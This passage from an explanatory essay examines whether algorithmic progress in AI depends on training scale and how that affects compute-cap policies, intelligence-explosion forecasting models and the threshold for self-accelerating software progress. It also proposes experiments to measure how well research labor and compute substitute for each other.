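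Scale dependence also matters for proposals to slow AI down. Forethought discusses one that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability is said to fall threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit would match a current run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP. If progress at fixed compute is only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would match a current run of about 1.6×10^25 FLOP. The limit would then remain effective for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

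AI 2040 proposes the opposite policy, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. This looks harder to carry out, because scale-dependent ideas are easier to notice in larger runs and it would be difficult to keep researchers from finding them.

### How forecasting models handle scale

Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no model of a software intelligence explosion that explicitly counted growth in training compute as a source of software progress. Some of these models included the compute used for experiments, which is a different bottleneck. A laboratory could have plenty of compute for testing ideas and still gain little from them if its final training runs had stopped growing.

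Epoch AI's *GATE* treats algorithmic gains as constant across scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) places the AI Futures Project's 2025 model in a family that measures research as a single quantity. Epoch AI's remark would apply to that model too, so neither model appears to let the gain from an idea vary with the size of the run.

Cunningham and colleagues take a simpler approach that doesn't require an estimate of σ. They ask whether a small improvement in AI capability speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement, and multiply three factors:

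- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort
- the increase in research effort from a more capable AI
- the increase in capability from more efficient software

Software progress accelerates by itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1. The first is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines results from many benchmarks. The third is about 6.5, so the second has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

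Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with recent models, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on productivity was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give about 4% per point. But they also think the effect of each point is growing.

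Scale dependence affects the third factor. There is plenty of data on how capability rises with training compute, but little on how it rises with software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling either has the same effect, and acknowledge that this assumption fails if software gains depend on scale. Scale also affects the first factor, because the rate of software progress varies with the scale at which researchers measure it. The table recalculates the 15% threshold for other rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their other assumptions.

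| Software progress per year | Source of the rate | Required increase in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs | 18% |
| 3× | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 15% |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 7% |

With Epoch AI's rate, the threshold for acceleration falls to 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. But that rate comes from a period when training runs were growing, and the 7% threshold holds only if progress would have been just as fast without that growth. The rates for small and frontier runs also cover only the first stage of training, so they leave out some gains that Epoch AI includes. The choice of rate can therefore reverse the conclusion, even before considering whether experiments would become a bottleneck.

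In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI systems to improve fast enough in two ways. They have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and they have to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew uncertain inputs from plausible ranges.

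Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. The efficiency condition is also only narrowly met, with a central ratio of 1.07 against a required 1. If growing training runs caused more than about 7% of the measured efficiency gains, the ratio would fall below 1. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

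### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Epoch AI suggests repeating ablations with much more compute, to see whether the gap between old and new methods keeps growing as the small runs predict. It also proposes measuring software progress in the later stages of training and observing how progress changes when researchers are short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, along with how they divide their compute between experiments and AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so AI labor may increasingly compete with experiments for the same chips.

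The most direct test of how well labor and compute substitute for each other would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is expensive and suggest using AI labor in place of human labor to make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

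Doubling an input is too small a change to answer the question, though. In Davidson's equal-weight formula, doubling labor speeds up progress by 1.38× if ρ is −0.4 and by 1.41× if it is 0. Neither a survey of managers nor a trial with a few teams could detect that difference. A large cut in compute would be more informative. With a hundredth of the usual compute and the same labor, a team would work at about 4% of its normal pace if ρ is −0.4 and 10% if it is 0.

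Such a trial would also need a fair way to score the results. A team with little compute might find many improvements for small models and look productive if scored only on those models. The researchers running the trial would have to use each team's best ideas to train much larger models, with the same compute for every team. Otherwise they would be assuming that small-scale gains carry over to large models, which is the point in dispute. Only a few companies have enough compute to train those larger models near frontier scale.
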